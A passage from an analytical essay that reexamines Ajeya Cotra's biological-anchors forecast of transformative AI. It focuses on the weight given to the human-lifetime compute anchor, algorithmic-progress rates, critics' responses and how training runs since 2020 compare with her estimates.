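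That gain would come early in the forecast. In 2020, a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP, so 10^28 FLOP cost $100 billion. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, which would cut the cost to about $6 billion in 2030 and $1.2 billion in 2036, before counting any improvement in algorithms.

The same method gives a rough idea of the effect on her dates. If R is the combined probability from everything except the lifetime anchor, and L is the share of the lifetime curve that developers can afford by a given year, then:

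probability with a 30% weight = 0.30 × L + 0.70 × R

R follows from Cotra's published probabilities, which equal 0.05 × L + 0.95 × R. The values of L in the table are assumptions chosen to fit the general shape of her curve.

| Year | Cotra's best guess | Assumed share of the lifetime curve within reach (L) | Probability with a 30% weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2036 | 18% | 67% | 31% |
| 2052 | 50% | 85% | 59% |
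| 2100 | 80% | 95% | 84% |

Linear interpolation between the first two rows gives a new median of about 2047, five years earlier than Cotra's. The early end of the forecast moves proportionally more. Cotra's model reached a 10% probability in about 2032. With a 30% weight on the lifetime anchor, the probability would have been close to 10% in 2025, when she expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion. Given cheaper hardware and the algorithmic improvement she assumed, that run would have been equivalent to about 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms, which covers just under 30% of the lifetime curve.

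Open Philanthropy might have changed its spending if the early probability was in the tens of percent. Cotra's 18% was borderline, but 31% would have been clearly in that range.

She didn't present 18% as precise, and elsewhere she put the figure at roughly 15%. She also made a conservative and an aggressive forecast, and thought any figure between the two might be defensible for 2036.

| Forecast | Probability by 2036 | Median year | Probability by 2100 |
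| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 2% | 2090 | 60% |
| Best guess | 18% | about 2050 | 80% |
| Aggressive | 45% | 2040 | 90% |

The highest figure for 2036 is more than 20 times the lowest, while the highest for 2100 is 1.5 times the lowest. Raising the lifetime weight to 30% would have moved the 2036 figure nearly halfway from her best guess to her aggressive forecast.

### The slow fall in the requirement

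A second assumption limited the lifetime anchor's effect on the forecast. Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the computation needed under every hypothesis, but she assumed the slowest rate of improvement for the lifetime anchor and one of the two lowest limits on total improvement. The last column below follows from her rates.

| Hypothesis | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest total reduction | Reduction by 2036 |
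| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime anchor | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 24-fold |
| Short-horizon network | 3 years | 100-fold | 40-fold |
| Genome anchor | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 40-fold |
| Medium-horizon network | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 256-fold |
| Long-horizon network | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 256-fold |
| Evolution anchor | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 256-fold |

Under the lifetime hypothesis, the central estimate of the computation required therefore falls from 10^28 FLOP in 2020 to about 4 × 10^26 in 2036. It reaches its limit of 10^26 in the early 2040s and stays there for the rest of the century, still a hundred times the computation of a human upbringing. A reader who agrees with Byrnes that engineers could eventually match or beat the brain would find this limit much too pessimistic.

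The rates came from very little evidence. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best-known model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also found that the time software took to solve a standard type of optimisation problem had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. Christiano read an older survey of six fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

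Cotra chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested, for two reasons. Large groups of researchers had competed directly on these narrow benchmarks, but nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model in the same way. Such a model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control. She expected many readers to change these numbers, some of them in the opposite direction.

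For the lifetime anchor, her adjustment lengthened the time it takes the compute requirement to halve from 16 months to 42. Over ten years, the requirement therefore falls by a factor of 7 instead of 180. At the faster rate, it would have dropped to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP by 2030 instead of 1.4 × 10^27, unless it reached the limit first.

With a 5% weight, the lifetime hypothesis can never add more than five percentage points to the forecast, however fast algorithms improve. The rate of improvement determines how soon the hypothesis adds those points. Faster improvement also brings the hypotheses that require more compute within reach sooner, so the lifetime weight matters for a shorter time.

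### Why the forecast came out late

In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes the forecast's error to the growth rate it assumed for *effective compute*, which is the computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but later measurements showed that it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and hardware prices, but didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Their largest error was on algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. The measured increase was 200%, a tripling.

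Alexander thought the AlexNet comparison had misled Cotra because matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the available gains on it. Progress is much faster on tasks at the frontier, where more is left to improve.

He also argued that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out. A forecast based only on a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days gives almost the same date as all six hypotheses together. With about twelve orders of magnitude to cross, he thought an error in an exponential growth rate would matter much more than the differences between horizon lengths.

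To test the second claim, the table shows how many years of steady growth it takes to get from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to each central estimate. It leaves out the slowdown in spending that any real forecast has to include, so only the differences between the figures are informative.

| Central estimate | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime anchor, 10^28 FLOP | 8 | 4 |
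| Short-horizon network, 10^31 FLOP | 14 | 7 |
| Medium-horizon network, 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 20 | 11 |
| Long-horizon network, 10^38 FLOP | 26 | 14 |
| Evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP | 32 | 17 |

Correcting the growth rate moves the forecast for the medium-horizon network nine years earlier. Replacing that network with the lifetime anchor moves the forecast twelve years earlier at the old growth rate and about six at the new one. So for someone choosing between the two anchors, the choice matters about as much as the growth rate. It matters less in Cotra's model because she averaged the anchors.

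Alexander relied on a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which doesn't fully support his conclusion. Crox worked with Davidson's model, an extension of Cotra's framework that forecasts when AI could do all the work in the economy. It originally gave a date of about 2040. Crox made two changes, and reported the effect of each:

| Change to Davidson's model | Forecast date for full automation |
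| --- | --- |
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

(Crox's growth figures also differ from Alexander's. He put the measured rate at about 12-fold a year and the model's original rate at about 2.5-fold.)

After considering faster and slower scenarios, Crox settled on a date of about 2030. Alexander presented this as the result of putting measured growth rates into the model, but those rates alone brought the date forward only to late 2034. Lowering the amount of computation required, which the anchors estimate, had at least as large an effect.

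Crox based his lower requirement on estimates about existing AI systems rather than on biology. He estimated that the best AI systems of 2024 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate roughly 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Together, these figures put full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, down from 10^36. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% estimate was hard to support with data, and he tried values from 1% to 10%.

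Crox's figure of 2 × 10^32 FLOP is 20,000 times the lifetime anchor's central estimate, so it does not vindicate that anchor. It falls between the estimates for the short-horizon and medium-horizon networks, and would be higher still with the algorithms of 2020. If Crox is right, Cotra's forecast was late partly because she and Davidson overestimated the computation needed for training, but a reader could correct that by moving weight to the short-horizon network and leaving the lifetime anchor at 5%.

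Marius Hobbhahn had already changed Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He assumed faster algorithmic progress and a smaller AI model, and he moved weight from the evolution and genome anchors to hypotheses that require less compute.

| Version | Lifetime weight | Short-horizon weight | Time for algorithms to double in efficiency | Model's computing rate relative to the brain | Median year |
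| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | 5% | 20% | 2 to 3.5 years | 10 times | about 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, personal view | 10% | 30% | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 0.6 times | about 2041 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess within the model | 10% | 24% | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 0.3 times | about 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | 16% | 40% | 1 to 1.3 years | 0.1 times | about 2032 |

Hobbhahn changed several inputs at once, so the effect of the lifetime weight can't be isolated from the table. But two versions with the same 10% weight have medians five years apart, so the weight is not the main cause of the differences. He warned that the weights in his personal view are not very meaningful, since he had adjusted them to allow for risks outside the model, such as wars and pandemics. In December 2023, he added that he now expected transformative AI even sooner than in his aggressive version.

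One reader of Alexander's retrospective doubted that any single input was to blame. He suspected that social pressure had largely settled the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose that rate because there was hardly any research on it. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her forecast through about five other changes, so she did have other inputs to adjust. These changes show that the model left room for judgement, as the lifetime weight also does, but they aren't evidence that she used that room to reach a date she wanted.

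### Averaging rival hypotheses

Cotra's choice to average the hypotheses also has a large effect on the early end of the forecast. Roodman objected to averaging and brought up the rule for multiplying curves, mainly to argue for a single framework that would reconcile the anchors, not as a procedure for Cotra to apply mechanically. If six bell curves are centred on Cotra's central estimates, each with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, their product is a single curve centred near 10^34 FLOP, very close to the medium-horizon estimate, with a standard deviation of only two orders of magnitude. The median hardly moves, but the probability that 10^28 FLOP is enough falls to about one in a thousand. In Cotra's average, the lifetime anchor alone contributes 2.5 percentage points to that probability.

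Averaging the six hypotheses preserves an unlikely one's influence on early dates, which the other five could cancel if the hypotheses were multiplied instead. Averaging suits Cotra's hypotheses better because she meant them as rival accounts.

J Bostock accepted that forecasters can average rival accounts but thought Cotra's weren't good enough to average. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), Bostock's reply to the retrospective, compares the method with rough estimates that multiply several guesses together. If each of five guesses is wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four to five. But a single guess with no connection to reality makes the whole answer meaningless, and averaging several such answers makes the problem harder to see.

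Bostock found it damning that most of the evolution anchor's computation happens in nematode worms, which Bostock considered irrelevant to how human intelligence arose. Bostock thought Alexander's defence, that the extremes cancel out, made the problem worse, and compared it to an economist's growth forecast that gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and another 10% to the arrival of generous aliens. Those two might cancel out, but nobody would trust the other 80% of the forecast.

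This is a strong objection to using the average as evidence that the method works. It is weaker against the lifetime anchor, which doesn't depend on worms or on the evolution anchor's weight. A reader who rejects the evolution anchor completely still has to decide how likely it is that 10^28 FLOP would be enough.

Bostock also disputed Alexander's view that progress had followed the path Cotra expected. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them do more computation while answering a question, and the training total doesn't include that computation. Bostock estimated that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before it. One commenter replied that the new method had brought about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon costs more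 than hiring people, so it doesn't change the long-run trend. In Cotra's framework, a method that gets more ability out of the same training run counts as algorithmic progress, so this one would lower the training requirement without affecting how plausible any of the anchors is.

Alexander's claim that the anchors cancel out is about right for the median, because the medium-horizon network is in the middle of the six. It doesn't hold for the early years, when the evolution anchor and the long-horizon network contribute almost nothing and so can't offset the lifetime anchor. If two-thirds of the lifetime curve was within reach by 2036, the 5% weight supplied more than three of the 18 percentage points in Cotra's best guess for that year.

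## The case for giving it more weight

Most of Cotra's critics expected transformative AI sooner than she did, but a forecaster can reach earlier dates without favouring the lifetime anchor, by assuming faster algorithmic progress or moving weight to the short-horizon network. To justify more weight on the lifetime anchor, a critic has to explain why a training run not far above the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes each tried to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expected earlier dates but thought none of the six anchors was worth using.

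In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, called Cotra's framework the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to the models climate scientists use, rather than to extending a graph of past temperatures. He thought other forecasters should change its inputs, not average its answer with those of other methods. Someone who believes that data is the bottleneck, for instance, can put most of the probability on very high requirements and replace Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with a forecast of data collection. Kokotajlo himself wanted the curve for the 2020 training requirement "substantially to the left", meaning towards less computation.

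### What aeroplanes suggest about brains

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), Kokotajlo argued that the things brains do and neural networks don't are almost no evidence against AI arriving soon, because brains would have these features even if transformative AI were easy to build. People who doubt that AI will arrive soon often point out that brains learn from less data, reorganise themselves after an injury, and may depend on chemistry that neural networks leave out.

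Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough, evolution wouldn't have produced one. A brain that large would use ten times the energy and be hard to carry around or give birth to, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators many more chances. Natural selection was already acting on millions of animals over millions of generations, so it could find intricate and efficient designs without extra trials. Kokotajlo suggested that much of the brain's complexity may not contribute to intelligence, but instead make animals want the things that help them reproduce.

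Kokotajlo compared this with the invention of flight. In the late 19th century, a sceptic could have pointed out that birds flap their wings, sense tiny eddies in the air and soar for long distances in a way nobody could explain. None of this mattered much for building the first aeroplanes. Kokotajlo guessed that the important quantity was an engine's power relative to its weight, and had a research assistant collect figures for historical engines. The ratio improved steadily, and people first flew at about the time it matched the ratio for bird muscle. He concluded that insight and experiment had determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

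He proposed that the corresponding quantities for AI are the size of the network and the length of its training. The milestone to watch would then be a network as big as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. If that failed, he would make both numbers ten times larger and try again, repeating this if necessary. He expected the increase to make it easier to find a design that works, though he didn't expect a bad design to start working merely because it was bigger.

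One such step up from lifetime compute gives 10^26 FLOP, and two give 10^28, which is Cotra's central estimate for the lifetime anchor. So the two of them considered about the same range of computation but disagreed about how likely a training run in that range was to succeed.

Kokotajlo called the precedent of flight weak evidence for the milestone, to which he assigned no percentage. He wanted somebody to study other cases in which engineers had tried to match something in nature. One reader suggested nuclear fusion, which happens naturally only in stars. Physicists have long known that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, yet fusion power has been very hard to achieve. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, so flight may be the easier problem.

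The comparison is also weak because nobody has shown that intelligence requires some minimum amount of training, or that a human childhood is close to it. Flight does have a minimum requirement, since anything heavier than air has to produce enough power to hold itself up, and this makes bird muscle a useful guide to what an aeroplane needs. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he hadn't argued for size and training time as the key quantities.

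He also argued that a good objection based on the brain would have to show that transformative AI needs a particular feature of the brain, and that researchers won't find a way to reproduce it soon after they have enough computation. He thought Cotra's point about sample efficiency could be developed into such an objection. An AI that learned slowly might be able to drive trucks, but by the time it had enough experience to run a company or design chips, the world would have changed and it would have made many expensive mistakes. Researchers had also been trying to make learning more efficient for decades, and although larger networks need less data, the trend suggested that they would still learn less efficiently than people after growing by a few more orders of magnitude.

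Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would need a bird's energy efficiency and its control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need the efficiency, and control wasn't very difficult to achieve. Cotra later gave up the idea that the first transformative models must learn efficiently, so her view moved towards his on this point. But his analogy shows only that the objection might fail, and he offered no separate evidence that it did.

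### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo's next essay, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (March 2021), was about the curve as a whole. He imagined that all computers had become 10^12 times faster in 2016. DeepMind would then have used 10^35 FLOP on AlphaStar instead of 10^23. He asked how likely it was that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020, which is a way of asking how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP would be enough to build it with 2020 methods.

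To help readers imagine the answer, he described five projects:

- A game-playing network the size of a human brain, which would practise each of the 30,000 games in a large online store for as long as AlphaStar practised StarCraft. This would take about 10^34 FLOP.
- A language model with 10^17 parameters, almost a million times as many as GPT-3, whose copies would divide up tasks among themselves like the staff of a large office.
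- A rerun of evolution in a simulated world, at a millionth of the computation Cotra estimated for the real thing.
- Automated engineering, in which a program would design rockets or tiny machines by testing huge numbers of variations in detailed simulations.
- A search through simulated brains. Simulating one roughly for a year would take about 10^25 FLOP, so the budget would cover 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

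Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability that this world would get transformative AI within the five years. He said he would have given 99% if he had ignored the possibility that other people knew something he didn't. Cotra's curve gave about 50% at the same amount of compute. He calculated that someone who answered 80% should have a median date for transformative AI of around 2040, compared with around 2050 for Cotra.

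Readers raised two main objections. The first was that Kokotajlo had described what would go into these projects but said much less about what would come out. On this view, his description of the engineering project amounts to a claim that more computation would be useful for engineering simulations. The second objection was to the simulated brains. One reader calculated from Kokotajlo's figures that simulating 100 generations of 100 roundworms, of a species with only 302 neurons, would cost about $3, but knew of no simulation as impressive as a real worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron than people. He considered the simulated-brain project the least promising of the five, though still more likely than not to succeed.

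After talking to people who gave lower answers, he listed some ways 10^35 FLOP might not be enough. For example, he gave perhaps a 20% chance that existing networks would stop improving with size within the next six orders of magnitude. Another forecaster answered 70%, and was most unsure whether researchers could adapt their algorithms quickly enough to such large compute budgets.

The thought experiment provides little evidence about the lifetime anchor in particular. Its figure of 10^35 FLOP is seven orders of magnitude above the anchor's central estimate, and it also exceeds the central estimates of the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses. A reader persuaded by Kokotajlo could make a large part of the change by moving weight from the long-horizon network and the evolution anchor to the short-horizon network, while leaving the lifetime anchor at 5%. In a later discussion,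 Kokotajlo wrote that he wouldn't put very much weight on the brain-sized networks either, but he didn't say how he would divide the weight instead.

### Lifetime compute as a measure of intelligence

Jacob Cannell went much further. He had argued since 2015 that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine and that AI would catch up with it once computers did. In 2022, he proposed that the abilities of any efficient learner, animal or artificial, depend mainly on one number:

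training compute = operations per unit of time × length of training

An animal's training time is the time it takes to grow up. Cannell calculated the number for a range of brains and AI systems and found that ranking them by it gave roughly the order of ability he expected. The table pairs some of his brains with AI systems that used a similar amount of computation.

| Brain or brain region | FLOP while growing up | AI system | FLOP in training |
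| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | AlexNet, which recognises images | 5 × 10^17 |
| Visual cortex of an owl monkey | 10^21 | CLIP, which recognises images | 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | Chinchilla, a language model | 6 × 10^23 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 | none on his list | |

His estimate of the computation in a human upbringing is ten times Cotra's, because he thought the brain's activity was equivalent to about 10^16 FLOP/s on current hardware. He expected large training runs to reach the human range between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% probability of artificial general intelligence by 2032.

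Cannell counted a single lifetime, without adding evolution's work, because he thought evolution had produced very little that researchers would need to find. The genome can hold only about as much information as a tiny brain. The main parts of the human brain are also present in other mammals, and too few genetic changes separate people from their recent ancestors to have produced a new architecture. He regarded the human brain as an ordinary primate brain that had grown larger and trained for longer. Once people could use language to pass on what they had learned, each generation could also train on the experience of earlier ones. If he is right, the need to search for a learning algorithm is not a strong objection to the lifetime anchor.

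He also rejected Cotra's argument about data. Like some of her readers, he counted everything the senses take in, and by that count a person has far more data than GPT-3 had.

Even so, Cannell didn't think that every training run above 10^25 FLOP would produce general intelligence. He expected software to lag somewhat behind hardware, and gave each early project in the human range only a small chance of success. A shortage of computation would remain a likely cause of failure until projects used several orders of magnitude more than the brain. Cotra's lifetime curve is centred in that region, so his view resembles giving her lifetime hypothesis most of the weight, with a smaller correction.

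Cannell also claimed that Cotra's neural-network formula fails when applied to the past, because it would have implied that vision as good as a monkey's was far from achievable in 2022. He didn't publish the calculation, and one commenter urged him to, saying it could be strong evidence for earlier dates. The numbers he gave are enough for a rough version. An owl monkey's visual cortex has about a thousandth of the capacity of a human brain. For a model a thousandth the size of Cotra's brain-sized network, with a horizon of one second, her formula gives about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. CLIP, which Cannell ranked somewhere between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a person, needed about 10^21 FLOP.

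If that ranking is fair, the formula overestimates the compute needed by a factor of more than 10,000. The mistake could be in the assumption that a network has to be as large as the brain tissue it replaces, rather than in how the formula relates size to data. In that case, CLIP is evidence for the version of the lifetime anchor that Cotra found most plausible, in which a model much smaller than a brain is enough. But transforming the economy requires far more than recognising images.

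The ranking is the weak point in Cannell's argument. His article originally said that VPT played Minecraft as well as trained people. An organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI called this "wildly false", and Cannell changed it to the narrower claim that VPT could craft diamond tools. Another reader thought that Gato, a DeepMind program trained on many different tasks, was less capable than a typical lizard, while Cannell would have put it closer to a raven. By his own figures, a raven's upbringing involves 2,000 times as much computation as a lizard's, so disagreements this large leave a lot of doubt about where the human threshold is.

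The good fit in Cannell's table is also less impressive than it looks. His examples run from a roundworm at 10^11 FLOP to a person at 10^25, and across fourteen orders of magnitude, almost any quantity that grows with brain size would put the animals in about the right order. The table is reasonable evidence that training compute matters a great deal, but it can't show whether a machine needs the same amount as a person or a thousand times more, which is the difference Cotra's correction factor addresses.

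### A cheap training run after a discovery

Byrnes described the cheapest scenario of all. In his 2021 article on the lifetime anchor, he argued that training transformative AI could plausibly cost less than $10 million, and that industrial-scale systems for doing so could plausibly exist within ten years of a particular discovery. By "plausibly", he meant a probability of more than about 25%. Both claims depend on four assumptions:

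1. Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", which takes the form of a learning algorithm.
2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and not just a new architecture for one.
3. People are capable of understanding it, but nobody yet knows how it works.
4. Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI, and no other line of research will get there first.

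The $10 million is roughly what lifetime compute cost at the prices Cotra used, since Byrnes rejected her upward correction.

He based the ten years partly on the history of deep learning. AlexNet drew attention to neural networks in 2012. The main programming tools and Google's first specialised chips followed in 2015 and 2016, and GPT-2, with more than a billion parameters, appeared in 2019. Deep learning therefore took about seven years to go from a striking result to large-scale use. Byrnes guessed that a new algorithm would take three to six years, since companies already had the data centres and engineers and were used to spending millions of dollars on one model.

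The training runs might add a few years. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. The same hardware could perform 10^24 FLOP in 140 days, which would run a 30-year upbringing about 80 times faster than real time. This works only if a brain-like algorithm can run on many chips at once. One comparison based on how fast computers pass data suggested that the supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite simulate a brain even in real time. Byrnes thought it overstated the problem by a factor of about 1,000, because most connections in the brain are short and would stay within a single chip.

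Byrnes had also assumed, as a worst case, that such an algorithm would have to learn from its experiences one at a time. A commenter saw no reason to believe this, since AI developers routinely train on huge batches of experience in parallel. The commenter added that animals can't copy themselves and merge what the copies have learned, so they offer no evidence about whether their learning algorithms would allow it. Byrnes agreed that this might shorten training and revised the article, though he still thought some things must be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced mathematics. He expected one or two full-length runs to be enough, along with many smaller experiments. As far as he knew, OpenAI had needed only one full run for GPT-3.

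Byrnes argued for what follows from his four assumptions but did not estimate the probability that they are true. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that all four are true, and accepted 25% for the cheap training run, would arrive at 5%, the same as Cotra's weight. But that 5% would cover a discovery at any date, while Cotra's weight covers only what researchers could have found within a few years of 2020, so only part of that 5% belongs in Cotra's weight.

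### Yudkowsky's rejection of all the anchors

Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), argued that the whole method was a mistake. His main point was that we can't infer how much of something a machine will need from how much a brain uses, unless the machine uses it in the same way. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody should have predicted that AI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparisons of computation, including the lifetime anchor, were no better.

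Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late, but he presented this as a separate opinion based on his own understanding of AI. He avoided giving dates of his own. The closest he had come was a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030, which Astral Codex Ten mentioned in its review of the exchange.

Yudkowsky's first example, Moravec's forecast, may not support his argument. The forecast is a close precursor of the lifetime anchor, and Yudkowsky says it predicted strong AI around 2010. But readers who checked Moravec's book found a later date. Moravec wrote that a computer with humanlike power, which he put at 10^13 operations per second, would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. He expected machines to equal people in about 40 years, or around 2028. This forecast hasn't failed yet, and it is at the early end of the range Astral Codex Ten gave for current opinion in 2026,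 the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky later in December 2021. He said Cotra's method was the biggest influence on his own expectations, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. He thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions the report didn't make about how people would develop transformative AI. He saw the method as a way to put bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. If a certain amount of computation would be enough with known techniques, transformative AI should be possible by the time somebody can afford that much, and a better technique could only make it possible sooner.

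Yudkowsky had expected this defence. In his dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy calls its forecast a "soft upper bound", then admits that such a forecast may be predictably too late. It also admits that the forecast isn't even a good upper bound if not knowing how to build AI greatly increases the computation needed.

Karnofsky's reply is a reasonable defence of the late end of the forecast, but it does little to justify the 5% weight on the lifetime anchor. That weight mainly affects the probability of transformative AI arriving early, while an upper bound on the date depends on the hypotheses that require the most compute.

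One commenter thought that treating the anchors as bounds favoured the lifetime anchor over the neural networks. Suppose researchers always find a good algorithm soon after they have enough computation to run it. They should then match the brain by the time they have as much computation as the brain uses, or earlier if the brain's algorithm isn't the best possible. By this reasoning, lifetime compute gives a very early bound and the evolution anchor a late one. The brain-sized networks, which Cotra gave most of the weight, don't give a bound, because they assume that researchers will still be using today's algorithms at sizes where better ones may have replaced them. The argument depends on researchers finding good algorithms quickly, and Cotra doubted that they would find a much more efficient learning algorithm so soon.

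In December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement had held badly mistaken views about when AI would arrive, and had let those views control their funding. He asked readers to correct him before he made the criticism in full. In the discussion that followed, he summed up his old reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", and said he had called her dates too late only because people insisted that he name a direction.

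One reader thought this unfair to Cotra. Yudkowsky had never given a forecast, but the reader took his bet and some other remarks to imply a median between 2028 and 2030. If AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, which the reader considered about as likely as not, Cotra's published forecast will have been better than Yudkowsky's implied one.

Another reader in the same discussion came closer to defending the lifetime anchor. This reader dismissed the genome and evolution anchors as obviously wrong and found only two of Cotra's estimates plausible, 10^31 FLOP for the short-horizon network and 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime. Both would make transformative AI fairly easy to build. Dropping the other hypotheses and dividing all the probability between these two in proportion to Cotra's original weights would raise the lifetime anchor from 5% to 20%, without any new evidence for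 it.

### Where Cotra moved her own probability

Cotra's forecast moved towards her critics' in August 2022. Her median date for transformative AI went from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability of it arriving by 2036 rose from about 15% to about 35%. But the changes she described didn't favour the lifetime anchor. She added a hypothesis based on a brain-sized language model, which would take far more computation to train than the anchor's central estimate. Giving the anchor more weight would not have produced the same shift, since even a 30% weight would have brought her original median forward by only about five years.

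In a dialogue published in November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo, who had moved to OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their median estimates were 13 years away for Cotra, 4 for Kokotajlo and 40 for Erdil. They argued mostly about how far the language models of the time were from doing such jobs. Cotra couldn't have considered that question in 2020, when there was little to go on except comparisons with brains.

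Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before then.

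## What training runs since 2020 show

When Cotra chose her weights in July 2020, no publicly known training run had used as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. Some later runs have used more than a hundred times that amount. None has produced transformative AI by Cotra's definition, since the world economy is still growing by a few per cent a year rather than 30%. How strongly this counts against the lifetime anchor depends on how much a FLOP achieves in 2026 compared with 2020.

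### Runs above 10^24 FLOP

Anyone can estimate the computation behind an openly documented language model with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI and xAI haven't published totals for GPT-4 and Grok 3, so the figures for those two are outsiders' estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

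The best recent information comes from Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one family of Claude models and lowered his guess after Kaplan's announcement. He noted that Kaplan's "most" allows exceptions, and used 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models.

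| Threshold | Run | Release | Training FLOP | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | published parameters and tokens |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | outside estimate |
| 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | published parameters and tokens |
| 10^26 | Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4 to 5 × 10^26 | outside estimate |
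| 10^26 | Claude Fable 5.0 (Anthropic) | 2026 | perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess |
| below 10^26 | most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10^26 | Kaplan |

Some of these totals may leave out computation that helped to produce the model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, and usually count only the small model's training. A newsletter post from Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older language model's abilities with about 3% of the older model's training computation. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained one of the 2026 Claude models partly on the output of a larger Claude model. If so, a developer starting from nothing would have needed more computation than the smaller model's total to produce it.

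### Converting a 2026 run to 2020 terms

Because Cotra's weights assume the methods of 2020, it would be a mistake to set the raw 10^26 FLOP of a 2026 run beside the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 and conclude that developers are still a factor of a hundred short. The conversion is

2020-equivalent compute = training FLOP × (yearly efficiency gain)^(years since 2020)

The result depends heavily on the yearly gain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability was falling threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. Its main method gave a sixfold yearly gain. The Epoch AI post reviews these and other estimates and gives a guess of tenfold.

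| Yearly gain | Gain over six years | 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms | Position among Cotra's central estimates |
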